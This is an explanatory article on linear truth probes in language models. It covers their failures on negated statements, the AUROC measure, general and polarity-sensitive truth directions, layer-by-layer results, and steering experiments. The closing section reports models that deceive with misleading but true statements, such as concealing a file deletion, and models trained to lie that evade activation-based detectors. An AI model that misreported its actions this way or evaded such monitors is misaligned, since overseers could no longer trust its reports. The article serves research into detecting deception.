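4. Test it on statements about other topics.

Many truth probes are linear. If $h$ is the vector of activations for a statement and $\mu$ is the average vector in the training data, the probe computes

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

Training adjusts only $w$, which researchers call a truth direction. The further a statement's vector lies along $w$, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

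Negation is a good test because "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" has nearly the same words as "The earth orbits the sun" but the opposite truth value. A probe that has learned only which words belong together will give both statements similar scores. The test sentences are simple, and "not" applies to the whole claim, so there is little doubt about the correct labels.

### Below chance on negated statements

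Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from early 2023 that is now history. They used statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, and at first left the test topic out of the training data. Then they negated some of the statements about facts and companies. These are the percentages that the probes got right at three of the model's 60 layers, where guessing earns about 50:

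| Test statements | Negated statements in training | Last layer | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts | none | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts | about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | none | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies | none | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Negated companies | about facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

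When the probes were trained without negated statements, five of their six scores on negated statements were below chance. Those scores were still higher than BERT's 2.2 percent on the negated MoNLI pairs and the 17 to 19 percent that a probe ignoring "not" completely should have scored on the negated facts.

Adding negated statements about one topic to the training data helped only a little with negated statements about the other, even though the training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. But there may have been too few negated examples. For the test on facts, the training data had 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe could ignore "not" and lose little accuracy on the training data.

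They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022 that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If the probe gives them the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the loss for the pair is

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

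A probe can bring this loss to zero without any information about truth by giving every statement without "not" a probability of 1 and every statement with "not" a probability of 0. The outputs at the last layer were close to this pattern, averaging 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55.2 percent. CCS standardizes the activations of the two groups separately to prevent this, but the correction did not work here.

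### Four statements and the AUROC

Here is how a probe can be excellent on affirmative statements and worse than useless on negated ones. Suppose it detects only whether a city and a country belong together, and gives a score of 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't:

| Statement | Correct label | Do the names belong together? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | yes | 0.9 |
| Paris is in Japan | false | no | 0.1 |
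| Paris is not in France | false | yes | 0.9 |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | no | 0.1 |

Recent studies measure such probes by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{true}} > s_{\text{false}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{false}})$$

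A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random guessing gives about 0.5, and an exactly reversed ranking has an AUROC of 0. The probe in the table has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. On all four statements together, its AUROC is 0.5, about the same as random guessing.

The AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores rank the statements. A probe that gave true negated statements 0.3 and false ones 0.1 would have an AUROC of 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would label them all false and have an accuracy of 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracies are therefore not directly comparable with the AUROCs in later studies.

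### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suggest that probes can pick up this kind of feature, which they call "close association". It correlates with truth in affirmative statements such as "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones such as "Paris is not in France". Text probability follows a similar pattern. For LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country was France. Similarly, the models that Yoon and colleagues tested tended to repeat "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

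If a misleading feature correlates with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the other, training on both sets should keep the probe from relying on it. Marks and Tegmark tested this on three now-outdated LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on city statements and their negations generalized better than probes trained on the affirmative statements alone, mainly because they did better on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

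Adding "x is smaller than y" to training statements of the form "x is larger than y" also improved generalization, although neither form contains a negation or resembles most of the test statements. This supports the idea that opposites in general, not only statements with "not", help a probe discard misleading features.

### Separate directions for truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures geometrically in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found that true and false statements separate along two directions in a model's activations. One direction separates them in both affirmative and negated statements, while the other depends on the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

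Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, derives both from simple averages. Let $t_A$ be the vector from the average false affirmative statement to the average true one, and let $t_N$ be the same for negated statements. Up to their lengths, the general direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ are

$$t_G = \frac{t_A + t_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A - t_N}{2}$$

The name of $t_P$ is a little misleading, since $t_P$ doesn't separate negated statements from affirmative ones. It puts "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" on the same side, as does the probe in the four-statement example.

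These definitions show when a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. Such a probe points roughly along $t_A$, which is $t_G + t_P$, while true and false negated statements differ along $t_N$, which is $t_G - t_P$. Multiplying the two gives

$$t_A \cdot t_N = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

True negated statements get higher scores on average than false ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, and lower scores if $t_P$ is longer. If the two are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score.

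In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, Vicidomini found that $t_P$ was the longer of the two vectors, since the cosine of the angle between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model did contain information about whether they were true that the affirmative direction couldn't extract.

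Bürger and colleagues built a new kind of probe on this idea. According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, training finds a general truth direction and a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. The probe then combines a statement's positions along both. Bürger and colleagues report 95 percent accuracy on simple statements. For more realistic lies, which a language model produces in response to a prompt, the reported accuracy varies by source: 82 percent in a conference abstract, 93.8 percent on 52 scenarios in the slides by Bürger and colleagues, and 95 percent in an online summary of *Truth is Universal*.

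### The same model at different layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalized well. Someone who tested only affirmative statements could have chosen layer 4 without noticing the problem.

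To find the reason, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth each direction explained:

| Layer | Polarity-sensitive direction | General direction | What the formula above predicts for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | reversed ranking |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | close to guessing |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two | mostly correct ranking |

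The formula is only a guide here, because Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression rather than by taking differences between averages. Still, it fits the change from reversed to correct rankings. Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12, so the two directions of similar strength they found may describe an intermediate stage of processing.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same change across layers in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for affirmative and negated sentences. The two directions then became perpendicular and finally lined up in later layers. The model may first represent whether the names belong together and only later combine this with "not".

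### Is it the probe or the language model?

Levinstein and Herrmann saw the failure on negation as a weakness of the probing methods. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the language model matters more. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Language models | Topics on which the probes generalized |
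|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upward, linear probes and small neural networks performed almost equally well. Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes themselves weren't creating the distinction between true and false statements. On affirmative statements about animals, all four probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 after the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers.

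In the table, any AUROC above 0.5 counts as generalizing. This is a low bar, so even six out of six doesn't mean the probes classify negated statements reliably.

Bao and colleagues also probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For the two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, these were layers 12 and 13, near where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong. Some of the failures at that size might therefore disappear a few layers later. The kind of probe seems to matter least, but the comparison doesn't show whether the failures come from a limit of the model or a poor choice of layer.

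The largest models in these negation tests have 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the tests on the leading closed models of 2026, because probing requires access to a model's activations.

### Other features that pass the negation test

A probe that handles "not" has not simply learned which names belong together. It could still have learned something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several candidates, including whether a statement is commonly believed. Many people believe that bats are blind, for example, which is false:

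| Statement | True? | Commonly believed? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in France | no | no |
| Bats are blind | no | yes |
| Bats are not blind | yes | no |

A probe for common belief gets both statements about Paris right and both about bats wrong. Negation can't distinguish it from a probe for truth, because adding "not" reverses whether a statement is commonly believed as well as whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief either. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger et al. likewise accept that their general direction might be a combination of other features, and that only tests on many more kinds of text could make them confident that it isn't.

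### Counting, arithmetic and questions

Results on other logical forms are mixed. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on both affirmative and negated statements, the probes also generalized to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did worse with "or" on three of the six topics.

The probes had more trouble with counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on these five-city lists had an AUROC of about 0.82. A probe trained on two-city lists was almost perfect on those but reached only 0.57 on five-city lists. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country instead of counting. The difficulty appeared once lists had three cities. Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", also did much worse on sums with two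 or three. The harder statements are also longer, so Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that length contributed.

Changing the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements. When they added only the question, the directions stayed close to the original ones.

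An unreliable probe can still improve question answering. Bao and colleagues used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions. Before filtering, 55.3 percent of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3 percent of all the answers, and 64.1 percent of the accepted ones were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 93 percent of the correct answers and about 65 percent of the wrong ones.

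Training probes on more varied data may help. According to Poulis and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, found that probes trained on a single task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved generalization.

### From false statements to deception

Telling true statements from false ones is also easier than detecting when a model outputs something it represents as false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others. But the probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model gave up its original answer to a science question because a user who claimed to have a PhD preferred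 another one.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together performed well on each of them, so the poor transfer means that probes trained on simple facts had failed to isolate a general truth direction, not that the model lacks one.

A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, so even a direction that classifies every statement correctly may have no effect on the model's output. Researchers can test whether the model uses a direction by shifting the activations along it and checking whether the output changes.

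Marks and Tegmark did this while LLaMA-2-13B labeled statements about Spanish words as true or false. On their scale, 0 means that the push had no effect, and 1 means that the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it labeled genuinely true ones. These results are for probes whose direction is the difference between two averages:

| Training statements for the probe | Effect of pushing false statements toward "true" |
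|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 |
| Probable and improbable text, with no factual claims | 0.70 |

Adding negated statements strengthened the effect for cities, but adding "smaller than" statements weakened it, although they had made the probes more accurate on the same Spanish vocabulary. The direction for probable text worked almost as well as the one for cities, though its training had nothing to do with truth. So a strong effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction represents truth either. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, pushing along the general direction made the model slightly worse at favoring correct answers, while directions specific to one kind of statement helped.

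A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. For example, a model that has deleted a file might answer a question about it with "I haven't opened that folder today", which may be true but is still misleading.

Training can also make false statements harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained 13 reasoning models to lie and checked the models' written reasoning for evidence that they represented the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from training.
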